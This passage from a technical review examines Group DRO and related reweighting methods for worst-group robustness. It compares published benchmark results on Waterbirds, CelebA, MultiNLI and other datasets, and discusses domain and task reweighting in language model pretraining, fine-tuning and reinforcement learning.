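Broad groups can hide a subgroup on which the model does worse. In the skin lesion photographs that Sohoni and colleagues studied, 48% of the benign images contain a coloured patch that makes them easy to recognise. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. It was 0.957 overall, 0.922 on images without a patch, and 0.875 on the subset that had required a biopsy. Splitting the images by patch alone would miss the lower score on biopsied lesions, which GEORGE's clusters revealed in 70% of runs. Identifying the subgroup was not enough to raise the score, since group DRO with the true labels also scored 0.875.

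Choosing which groups to list takes judgement, as CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, shows. Its standard test covers eight identities that a comment may mention, including "Muslim", "Christian" and "other religion". Whoever wrote the list therefore gave Islam and Christianity guarantees of their own and put every other faith into one average. That average can be high even when accuracy on one faith is low. If comments about one faith made up a tenth of the "other religion" category and the model got half of them right, 90% accuracy on the rest would still give the category 86%.

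Splitting the data as finely as possible leaves too few examples in each group. Each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and the number of examples that the convergence guarantees require grows at least as fast. Tan and colleagues point out that when a category such as a patient's other illnesses has hundreds of values, the rarest one limits how large a balanced sample can be. Small groups also make accuracy estimates unreliable. If 64 groups all have a true accuracy of 90% and the validation set has 20 examples of each, more likely than not at least one group will score 70% or lower by chance, and researchers would then tune the model to fix a failure that doesn't exist.

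Statistics can help determine how many examples a group needs, but not whether its members deserve separate protection. That decision can have a large effect under Group DRO, because any listed group, however small, can end up with nearly all the weight. One compromise is to test on finer groups than the ones used in training. On CivilComments, Liu and colleagues trained Group DRO on four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of a set of identities. They then tested it on 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

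## Measured results against simpler methods

A simpler way to use the group labels that Group DRO needs is to sample every group equally often and train as usual. Equal sampling already removes the advantage of the large groups, so the adversary is worth using only if its changing weights give better results than that fixed balance. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, upweighting (implemented as equal sampling) and Group DRO on the three standard tasks. For every method, they kept the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

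| Dataset | Accuracy | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On the two image tasks, upweighting alone produced 86–88% of Group DRO's gain over ERM. Group DRO's lead over upweighting is about two standard errors on Waterbirds and about one and a half on CelebA, where it amounts to ten more correct answers among the 180 blond men in the test set. The lead is much clearer on MultiNLI, at 13 points and six standard errors.

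Group DRO also had more settings to tune on the image tasks. Sagawa and colleagues tried three L2 penalties for every method, but for Group DRO they also tried six values of the group adjustment $C$ at one of those penalties, which gave it eight combinations against three. They restricted the search to one penalty to keep this advantage small, but it may still explain the lead on Waterbirds. Without the adjustment, their Group DRO runs there reached 84.6% with the strong penalty and 86.0% after one epoch, both below upweighting's 88.0%. On CelebA, the unadjusted runs reached 86.7% and 88.3%, both above upweighting's 83.3%. MultiNLI, where Group DRO's win is clearest, is also the fairest comparison, because no method had a penalty or an adjustment to tune.

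Upweighting probably failed on MultiNLI because it weights the groups equally even though they are not equally hard. With equal sampling, training draws each of the 1,521 pairs in the smallest group about 23 times per epoch, or 68 times over three epochs. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can correct for this because once the network fits the repeated pairs, their loss falls and weight moves to groups whose loss is still high.

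### Discarding data from the larger groups

Subsampling randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest, and then trains as usual. Like upweighting, it gives the groups equal influence, but the two methods differ for a network that fits all its training data.

Upweighting leaves the number of majority examples unchanged, so a network that ignored the shortcut would still have to memorise many of them. Subsampling removes most of them. In the earlier example with 950 majority and 50 minority examples, cutting the majority to 50 lowers the memorisation needed when relying on the core feature from $462/s$ to about $46/s$. Relying on the spurious feature still needs $200/s$, so the core feature now requires less memorisation.

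In 2020, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that, as this argument predicts, increasing model size raised worst-group error with upweighting and lowered it with subsampling. On CelebA, subsampling keeps 1,387 images from each group, or 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best upweighted network, which was too small to fit the full training set, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

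That experiment did not include Group DRO. An error of 15.1% is an accuracy of 84.9%, four points below Group DRO's 88.9% in 2019, but the two results came from different networks. In Wang and colleagues' test on a small part of CelebA, subsampling scored about 12 points higher than Group DRO, but the difference was not much larger than its standard error.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed deep feature reweighting, a method that needs less computation. It trains a network by ERM, freezes everything except the final layer, and refits that layer on data with equal numbers from every group. The method assumes that the ERM network has already learned to detect both the bird and the background, but that its final layer gives the background too much weight. The balanced data should be new to the network, because if the network already fits them perfectly, there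 is almost no loss left to correct the final layer.

*Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists worst-group accuracies for this method, Group DRO, the equal sampling that Idrissi and colleagues tested in 2022, and the paper's own method, GSR. All four use validation labels for tuning, so the second column shows which group labels the training itself used.

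| Method | Labels used in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training set | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |
| Equal sampling | Training set | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| GSR | Validation set | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |

On the image tasks, equal sampling scored within about a point of the 2019 upweighting results. On MultiNLI, it scored almost five points higher than in 2019, which reduces Group DRO's lead from 13 points to 8. On CivilComments, it scored two points higher than Group DRO, but each result has a reported spread of about two points.

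Last-layer retraining comes within 1.5 points of Group DRO or beats it on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it is three points behind. Its small lead on Waterbirds may come from better data, since it trains on the validation set's waterbirds on land, of which there are about 135, compared with 56 in the training set. It is slightly behind on CelebA, where the validation set has far fewer blond men than the training set.

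GSR combines last-layer retraining with an adversary like Group DRO's.

1. Hold out part of the training set, for example 10%, and train the network by ERM on the rest.
2. Refit the last layer on the held-out examples, each of which has its own weight. These examples need no group labels.
3. Measure each group's loss on a labelled set taken from half of the validation data, and raise the weights of high-loss groups by the exponential rule.
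4. Estimate how each held-out example affects the weighted group losses, adjust the example weights to lower those losses, and return to step 2.

Averaged over the four datasets, GSR is one point better than balanced last-layer retraining. Its largest gain, 3.8 points, is on MultiNLI, where equal weights had done worst. Qiao and colleagues also found that the best models gave the groups unequal total weights. Both findings support using adaptive weights when groups differ in difficulty. But GSR also reweights examples within each group, so the group weights may not account for the whole gain.

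### Old figures in new tables

Qiao and colleagues reuse the 2019 Group DRO results for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Both the results and their margins of error match the 2019 figures to the decimal. Qiao and colleagues label the margins as standard deviations over five random seeds, but in 2019 they were binomial errors calculated from the number of test examples, so they don't show how much Group DRO's results vary between training runs.

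Other recent papers give different numbers. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) copies its numbers from a 2023 benchmark on subpopulation shift by Yang and colleagues. Luo and colleagues describe all the results in their table as means of three runs, but they copied at least some of them. Their Waterbirds and CelebA results for JTT, the method that trains twice, are the 2021 figures, reported without a spread.

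| Table | Group DRO on Waterbirds | Group DRO on CelebA | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 91.4% | 88.9% | Original runs |
| Qiao and colleagues, 2025 | 91.4% | 88.9% | Reprint of 2019 |
| Park and colleagues, 2025 | 78.6% | 89.0% | Reprint of the 2023 benchmark |
| Luo and colleagues, 2026 | 89.9% | 88.9% | Unclear |

The CelebA figures agree closely, but the Waterbirds figures differ by almost 13 points, nearly four times Group DRO's 2019 lead over upweighting on the same dataset. Whether a new method appears to improve on Group DRO can therefore depend on which figure it is compared with. Park and colleagues add a penalty on spurious features to a worst-group loss and reach 91.2% on Waterbirds, which is 12.6 points above the Group DRO figure in their table but 0.2 points below the 2019 figure.

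Comparisons between methods are more informative when all the runs come from the same study. Park and colleagues reprint results from a 2023 benchmark that includes ERM and a simple resampling baseline as well as Group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy on image datasets including MetaShift and ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The ColorMNIST figures do not come from the benchmark.

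| Dataset | ERM | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 87.4% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| ColorMNIST | 30.9% | 72.2% | 73.1% |

Resampling gained between 3 and 41 points over ERM, and Group DRO added at most 1.6 more. The difference between the two methods was about equal to the spread between runs on Waterbirds, about twice the spread on CelebA, and at least three times the spread on ColorMNIST. The two methods tied on MetaShift. None of these four datasets resembles MultiNLI, where Group DRO had its clearest win, so the results do not contradict that win. For image tasks, however, they suggest that most of the improvement people credit to Group DRO comes from balancing the groups.

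Qiao and colleagues also mention the 2023 benchmark's finding that optimising for the worst *class* can work surprisingly well for the worst group. This matters to anyone without group labels, because the method requires no extra labels.

### A 2026 test with eight images per minority group

The standard benchmarks are generous in one respect: even Waterbirds has 56 training images in its smallest group, and its validation set is balanced by design. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested much harder conditions. They note that earlier standardised benchmarks, which include DomainBed and WILDS, often had mixed results, and that ERM sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods. (DomainBed tests models on data from sources absent from training, a change that Group DRO does not claim to handle.)

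The study used five image tasks, each with two classes and one spurious attribute.

- **Squares** consists of computer-generated images. The label is the brightness of a small square, and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA smiling** asks whether a person is smiling. Delzer and Bender added a watermark whose opacity correlates with the label.
- **CelebA blond** is the familiar hair colour task, with gender as the spurious attribute.
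- **Camelyon17** asks whether a microscope image of tissue shows breast cancer metastases. Two hospitals produced the images, in slightly different colours.
- **Follicles** asks how mature an ovarian follicle is. Size correlates with maturity but is not a valid criterion.

For each of the first four tasks, Delzer and Bender built two datasets of 1,000 images, one with two minority groups and one with only one. Every minority group had eight training images and two validation images. They used Follicles unchanged, and its smallest group had 93 training images. The test sets were larger, and those for Squares, smiling and Camelyon17 were balanced.

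For each dataset, every method was used to repair the same ResNet-18, which had been trained from scratch by ERM. Group DRO updated all the layers, with an L2 penalty that was usually 0.1. Last-layer retraining used a balanced subset of the original training data, containing only 32 images for every dataset except Follicles.

The other three methods rely on explanations of the network's decisions. P-ClArC estimates which direction in the network's internal features corresponds to the spurious attribute, and removes that direction. RR-ClArC instead penalises the network if its output changes along that direction. CFKD uses an image generator to edit each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true label has changed too. If the teacher thinks it has not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

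The table shows worst-group test accuracy when the methods had the true group labels. CFKD does not use group labels.

| Dataset | Before repair | Group DRO | Last layer | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minorities | 1.8% | 50.3% | 4.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% |
| Squares, one minority | 12.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% |
| Smiling, two minorities | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% |
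| Smiling, one minority | 1.0% | 42.7% | 1.5% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% |
| Blond, two minorities | 38.2% | 39.4% | 35.8% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% |
| Blond, one minority | 40.6% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% |
| Camelyon17, two minorities | 9.2% | 53.9% | 23.0% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% |
| Camelyon17, one minority | 42.1% | 75.6% | 60.5% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
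| Mean | 22.3% | 48.4% | 35.8% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 47.9% |

Group DRO more than doubled the mean worst-group accuracy and beat last-layer retraining on seven of the nine datasets. It had the best result of any method on Camelyon17 with one minority group. But it trailed RR-ClArC by 12 points on average and CFKD by 15, and it made the network worse on the smiling task with two minority groups. It gained only 1.2 and 2.4 points on the hair colour task, which is two and four images in the smallest test group of 165.

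The study's main measure was the unweighted average of the four groups' accuracies. Delzer and Bender also used this average on the validation data to select the final model for every method except CFKD. For CFKD, they selected the model by how often the teacher agreed that an edited image had changed class. The mean of the main measure over the nine datasets was 64.7% before repair, 68.8% for last-layer retraining, 71.3% for Group DRO, 75.2% for P-ClArC, 78.9% for RR-ClArC and 84.1% for CFKD. Group DRO's lead over last-layer retraining was much smaller on this measure, and it scored lower than last-layer retraining on four datasets.

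Several features of the study make it weak evidence for a general ranking. In place of a human expert, Delzer and Bender used a network trained on balanced data as CFKD's teacher, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Both have also co-written earlier papers on CFKD. They trained one starting network per dataset, so the study doesn't measure how much the results would vary between runs. It also didn't include upweighting or subsampling, so it can't show whether the adversary itself helped. Group DRO's advantage over last-layer retraining may simply come from updating every layer.

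Using Group DRO as a repair method also put it at a disadvantage. On seven of the nine datasets, the ERM network already classified every training image correctly, so Group DRO started with almost no loss in any group. The strong L2 penalty probably had to pull the network away from its perfect fit before the group weights could matter, which would help explain why Group DRO typically took several hundred epochs to reach its best validation score. Last-layer retraining had the same problem more severely, because it had no strong penalty and reused images that the network had already fitted. Follicles was an exception because the network had classified only 81.6% of the balanced subset correctly, which left some loss to reduce, and last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy there. That lead may come from a single image, though, since 70.8% and 66.7% match 17 and 16 correct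 answers out of 24.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

Model selection was also difficult because a minority group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Misclassifying one of those images lowers the average of the four group accuracies by 12.5 points, while misclassifying one image from a group of 98 lowers it by about a quarter of a point. If errors are independent, a model that is right on half of a minority group will classify both validation images correctly a quarter of the time.

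Tuning a method with more settings gives more chances to pick a model that scores well in validation by luck. Delzer and Bender found that minor changes to RR-ClArC's settings could drastically change its results, and that validation scores were often a poor guide to the best setting. Group DRO needed a search over only five penalty strengths, and Delzer and Bender think this simplicity helped make its results more consistent than RR-ClArC's.

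They then repeated the tests with group labels inferred using SpRAy, a tool that clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each decision. A person usually had to mark out the clusters by hand. SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine datasets and failed on both versions of the hair colour task.

| Dataset | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minorities | 50.3% | 49.0% |
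| Squares, one minority | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Smiling, two minorities | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| Camelyon17, one minority | 75.6% | 38.6% |
| Follicles | 66.7% | 59.3% |

The labels for Squares were almost perfect, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed. On Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy fell by 37 points, to below the unrepaired network's 42.1%. On the smiling task it rose by 36 points, although only 20% of the images that SpRAy had placed in one of the minority groups belonged there. Bad labels are unlikely to be better than true ones, so this improvement more plausibly reflects how much chance affected the choice of model. Delzer and Bender give the same explanation for cases where inferred labels did better.

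### Labels, computing time and average accuracy

The methods also differ in how much compute they need. An epoch of Group DRO takes about as long as one of ERM or upweighting, but Group DRO has more settings to tune. Subsampling makes an epoch on CelebA about 29 times shorter. In the 2026 study, last-layer retraining typically finished within a few epochs, and P-ClArC within 25. Group DRO sometimes took over a thousand epochs, though its longest runs stayed under two hours because the datasets were small. CFKD needed the most compute because it had to train an image generator and produce four edited versions of every training and validation image.

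Group DRO and simple balancing differ little in average accuracy. In results from 2019, Group DRO was 1.6 points below upweighting on Waterbirds, equal to it on CelebA and 0.2 points above it on MultiNLI. In Park and colleagues' comparison, it was 0.2 to 0.6 points below resampling on all four datasets. Luo and colleagues list an average accuracy on Waterbirds of 93.3% for last-layer retraining and 92.0% for Group DRO. On CelebA, Group DRO is higher, at 93.9% against 91.3%.

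The methods differ most in how much labelling they need. Group DRO and upweighting need a group label for every training image, and tuning for the worst group requires labels for the validation images too. For Waterbirds, that makes 5,994 labels, while last-layer retraining can work with only the 1,199 in the validation set. Subsampling trains on very little data but saves almost no labelling, because someone first has to find the rare examples. Annotators had to label 162,770 photographs to find CelebA's 1,387 blond men.

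## Group DRO in language model training

The text used to train language models usually comes already divided into groups, because developers collect it from sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and web crawls, and each source, or domain, can serve as a group. For CelebA, annotators had to label every photograph before anyone could train on it with Group DRO.

The losses also behave differently. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is the cross-entropy on that prediction. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* that a model typically sees each passage only once in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Memorisation cannot drive the loss on new passages to zero, and text is never fully predictable. Every domain therefore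 keeps a substantial loss, and the group weights still affect which domains the model fits best.

Some domains are much less predictable than others, so plain Group DRO would give most of the weight to the least predictable one. The pretraining methods below avoid this by comparing each domain's loss with a baseline or by measuring progress.

Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, is more like the image benchmarks, because training often passes over the same examples several times. The losses fall further with more passes. In the 2019 experiments on MultiNLI, BERT fitted nearly all of the worst group's training pairs after twenty epochs but far fewer after three. Because the group weights multiply the losses, they still affect training in a short run but may have little effect in a long one.

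### DoReMi keeps the weights and discards the model

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses Group DRO to decide how much text to take from each domain. The method has three steps.

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on a default mixture of the domains.
2. Train a second model of the same size, called the proxy, by Group DRO. The group weights respond to its excess loss over the reference model.
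3. Average the group weights over all training steps and discard the proxy. Then train a large model in the ordinary way on text sampled in those proportions.

For each domain $g$, the algorithm computes an average over the $N_g$ tokens that the current batch contains from that domain:

$$\lambda_g=\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{j}\max\{\ell_\theta(j)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(j),\,0\}.$$

Here $\ell_\theta(j)$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(j)$ are the two models' losses on token $j$. The weights then follow the usual exponential rule, with a small uniform share mixed in:

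$$q_g^{(t)}=(1-c)\,\frac{q_g^{(t-1)}e^{\eta_q\lambda_g}}{\sum_h q_h^{(t-1)}e^{\eta_q\lambda_h}}+\frac{c}{m}.$$

Xie and colleagues set $\eta_q=1$, a hundred times the common default for image tasks, and $c=0.001$. The uniform share makes the influence of past losses on the weights fade over time. If all the excess losses became equal, the weights would drift most of the way back to uniform within a few thousand steps, whereas those of Algorithm 1 would stop changing.

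Replacing negative differences with zero can make the excess loss positive even when the proxy and reference models have the same average loss. Suppose the proxy has losses of 2 and 4 on two tokens, and the reference model has a loss of 3 on both. Both models average 3, but $\lambda_g$ is 0.5. A domain can therefore gain weight simply because the two models' losses differ on individual tokens.

The reference model's loss is also higher than the lowest attainable loss. If the default mixture neglects a domain, the reference model will predict that domain poorly, which sets the baseline too high. Xie and colleagues partly remedy this by repeating the procedure with a new reference model trained on the latest domain weights.

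The main experiment used the Pile, an 800 GB collection of text from 22 domains, with small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion. The proxy trained on all domains equally often, so it must have repeated the smallest ones. Its 200,000 steps included roughly 4.8 billion tokens per domain, while PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, has only about half a billion. A model of this size probably can't memorise that much text in about nine passes, but the one-pass argument does not strictly apply to such domains.

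| Domain | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (general web text) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| OpenWebText2 | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| PhilPapers | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% |

With the new mixture, the large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

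The large model also predicted text better in all 22 domains, even though DoReMi had reduced the shares of the training data given to 13 of them. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable domains need few examples, as do very unpredictable ones, where a model can learn little beyond a nearly uniform guess. Domains in between would then benefit most from extra data, and training on them would also improve predictions in other domains.

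The theory of convex games partly supports using the averaged weights, but it does not cover neural networks. The weights also depend on the proxy model. A proxy with a billion parameters increased the share of OpenWebText2 the most, rather than the share of Pile-CC, and Xie and colleagues think there may be several local optima.

On a second dataset, with eight domains, one round of DoReMi did about as well as giving each domain an equal share. After two rounds, it matched the accuracy of a mixture that earlier researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

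In a 2026 comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 150 billion tokens from 17 of the Pile's domains and tested them on 13 tasks. RegMix predicts good mixtures from the results of many small training runs. ByDoRe, their own method, learns a probability distribution over mixtures using validation data.

| Mixture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-chosen shares | 45.75% |
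| Pile-CC alone | 47.83% |
| DoReMi | 47.94% |
| RegMix | 48.22% |
| ByDoRe | 48.50% |

DoReMi beat the human-chosen shares by about two points, but training on Pile-CC alone did almost as well. Much of DoReMi's benefit on these tasks may therefore come from using more web text, which a developer could try without an adversary. But in a second test restricted to GitHub code and the Enron company's emails, DoReMi scored 38.18%, ahead of human-chosen shares at 37.72% and RegMix at 33.15%.

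Yuan and colleagues also found that DoReMi's weights oscillated strongly during training. They attribute this to noisy loss estimates, which arise because the model sees each passage only once. Seeing each passage only once also keeps the weights relevant during pretraining.

### Changing the mixture while the model trains

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, adjusted the domain shares while training the final model, without a proxy. They cut LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, down to models of 2.7 and 1.3 billion, and then trained these further. The cuts had damaged the model's knowledge of some domains more than others. With the original shares, further training brought the loss on GitHub below what they expected for a model this small, while the loss on C4, a large web dataset, stayed well above the expected level.

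Their method, dynamic batch loading, repeats the following steps at regular intervals.

1. Measure the model's loss on 2 million held-out tokens from each of the seven domains.
2. Subtract the domain's target loss, and replace a negative result with zero.
3. Multiply each domain's share by the exponential of the result, rescale the shares, and draw the next batches accordingly.

The target is the loss that a model of the same size would be expected to reach if trained from scratch, estimated from the larger LLaMA2 models. If C4 stays 0.1 above its target while GitHub is below its own, ten updates multiply the ratio of C4's share to GitHub's by $e$, about 2.7. A domain that reaches its target stops gaining share in this way, so unavoidable loss does not attract more data as long as the target includes it. The losses are measured on held-out text, so memorising a domain's training text would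 not hide poor performance on that domain.

The 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on 11 tasks after 50 billion tokens of further training. OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, a similar-sized model trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, averaged 55.7%. This comparison combines the effects of pruning and reweighting, so it does not show how much the changing shares contributed. However, Xia and colleagues report that keeping the original shares led to worse results on such tasks.

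Cao and colleagues tried a different weight update in the same software. They added a KL penalty for moving away from equal weights and extrapolated the weights before each model step. With equal step sizes, if a domain's weight has just risen from 0.20 to 0.22, the model trains with a weight of 0.24. Extrapolating can damp the swings between domains.

After 92.4 million tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.87% on 11 tasks with the new update and 48.91% with dynamic batch loading. Without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the lead shrinks from 0.96 to 0.34 points. The run also used less than 0.2% of the 50 billion tokens that Xia and colleagues used. Cao and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it is too small to show that the penalty or the extrapolation helps.

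In the methods so far, the groups are domains of the training data. Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, applied Group DRO to the tasks that the model should eventually perform. Their adversary compares the tasks by relative improvement,

$$r_n=\frac{L_n(\theta_t)-L_n(\theta_{t+1})}{L_n(\theta_t)},$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on task $n$. A task whose loss falls from 4.0 to 3.8 has improved by 5%, and one whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8 by 10%, so the adversary gives the first task more weight. The method then raises the shares of the domains whose gradients point in directions that would help the highly weighted tasks. It updates both sets of weights every 100 steps, which adds about 15% to the gradient computations in a setting with seven domains and six tasks.

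This removes the need for a reference model but brings back the problem of unavoidable loss in another form. A task that has reached its lowest attainable loss stops improving, so it looks the same as a task that needs more attention. Fan and colleagues found that training of their larger model concentrated on a single difficult task in the later stages. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to conflicts between tasks, but a task near its lowest attainable loss could also cause this.

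The table shows average accuracy on six reasoning tasks. DoGE also adapts the domain shares, but it weights the tasks equally.

| Model size | Equal domain shares | DoGE | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 40.89% | 42.45% | 44.16% |
| 700 million parameters | 48.11% | 48.72% | 49.56% |

At the larger size, GRAPE scored higher than equal shares on all six tasks, although by only 0.01 points on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. DoGE scored higher on three. GRAPE's lead over DoGE, the relevant comparison for Group DRO, falls from 1.7 points to 0.8 as the model grows. GRAPE uses validation data from the target tasks during training, which DoReMi does not, and the experiments did not compare the two.

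### Fine-tuning with smoothed losses and sparse weights

*STaR-DRO* tested Group DRO on a medical annotation task. Four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, had to assign communication codes and more specific sub-codes to sentences from messages between patients and clinicians, and quote the words that supported each choice. Each of the nine codes is a group. Two of them, for giving information and for patients acting as partners in their care, account for more than 65% of the labels. The rarest, for questions about social circumstances, has 26 examples.

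Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard Group DRO lowered the F1 scores of the three smaller models by an average of 1.91 points for codes and 1.64 for sub-codes. The paper's averages over all four models imply that it raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score by about 0.8 points, taking codes and sub-codes together.

The new method's average validation loss was 21.3% lower than ordinary fine-tuning's and 14.8% lower than Group DRO's, so Group DRO's loss was roughly 8% below ordinary fine-tuning's. If these averages cover the same models, Group DRO improved the loss while making the answers worse overall. This can happen because the loss depends on the probability of every token, while F1 depends only on whether the final labels are right.

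The new method smooths each code's loss with a moving average, then compares the averages across codes. Smoothing matters most for rare codes, because many batches contain few or no examples of them.

*STaR-DRO* then turns the smoothed losses into sparse weights. It uses a rule from the entmax family, which can produce zeros, instead of the usual exponential rule, which gives even an easy code some weight. The simplest sparse member of that family subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The exponential rule would give 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18.

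Finally, the method converts the weights into bounded multipliers for the training loss. A code with more than its neutral share of the weight gets a multiplier above 1, and every other code stays at 1. Emphasising a hard code therefore no longer reduces the weight of the easy ones. This makes the method closer to ordinary fine-tuning with extra weight on hard codes than to minimising the worst code's loss.

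It beat ordinary fine-tuning at annotating codes and sub-codes for all four Llama models, but only by an average of 1.08 points. The largest model reached F1 scores of 81.47 for codes and 69.30 for sub-codes. Across a wider set of models, validation loss fell in 70 of the 72 combinations of model and code.

The training set has only 1,268 sentences. A model with billions of parameters could probably memorise them, and the multipliers would then have little loss to scale. Smoothing would only delay this, because a moving average of losses near zero also approaches zero.

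### Reinforcement learning and the choice of hard problems

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained language models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Their baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which "group" means several attempts at the same problem, so it is not a form of Group DRO.

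For each problem, the model makes four attempts. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. GRPO standardises the four rewards $r_j$ using their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If all four rewards are equal, each $A_j$ is zero. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_j$ more likely and those with a negative $A_j$ less likely.

The new method, Prompt-GDRO, sorts the problems into ten bins by their recent pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. Problems move between bins as the model improves, so the groups change during training. An adversary keeps a moving average $S_b$ of the loss in each bin $b$ and multiplies the values $A_j$ for that bin's problems by $e^{0.65\,S_b}$, up to a maximum of 15.

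| Model size | Pass@8, GRPO | Pass@8, Prompt-GDRO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.74% | 55.68% | 9.74% |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.31% | 63.70% | 13.13% |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.04% | 67.60% | 8.96% |

The gains are 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. The results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so chance fluctuations may have raised them somewhat for both methods. Panaganti and colleagues compared the method only with uniform GRPO, so the gains don't show that an adversary is better than a simpler way of favouring certain problems.

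It is also unclear whether the adversary favours the hardest problems. Bin 0 is defined as problems with a pass@8 below 10%, which are the hardest, but the caption of the main figure describes it as solved. The caption describes bins 6 to 8, where the adversary concentrates its weight, as the frontier of the model's reasoning. By the definition, these bins contain problems with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%, which a single attempt solves about 11% to 25% of the time if attempts are independent. On that reading, the adversary favours difficult problems that the model can sometimes solve rather than the worst group.

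Concentrating on them may still make sense. If all four attempts at a problem fail, each $A_j$ is zero, so the problem gives no reward signal however large its weight. This happens 96% of the time for a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts.

A more serious difficulty is that the rewards cancel out in the loss that the adversary receives. In the published equations, as long as the model has not changed since it made the attempts, the loss of attempt $j$ is $-A_j$ plus a small penalty, where $A_j$ is the standardised reward. The adversary uses the average loss over the four attempts, but the standardised rewards always sum to zero. They are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58 when one answer is correct, and the signs reverse when three are correct. Their average is zero in both cases, so it does not show which problem is harder.

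The remaining parts are the penalty, which is 0.001 times a KL divergence from the original model, and small differences that arise if the model changes between making the attempts and computing the loss. Neither directly measures difficulty. $S_b$ would have to be about 1.07 to double a bin's multiplier, and the penalty alone would reach that only at a divergence above 1,000.

Panaganti and colleagues also divide each bin's loss by its share of the batch, which magnifies small values in rare bins. The weights could therefore reflect a bin's rarity more than its difficulty. Under the published description, high loss does not easily explain the strongly uneven weights in the figures, though the code may use a different signal from the equations.

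A smaller study on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, measured worst-group performance directly. The worst group's accuracy on single attempts was about 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a more standard version of Group DRO and 39.6% with the smoothed version. These results are better evidence than the gains in overall pass@8 that the worst group benefits, but they leave the question about the signal open.

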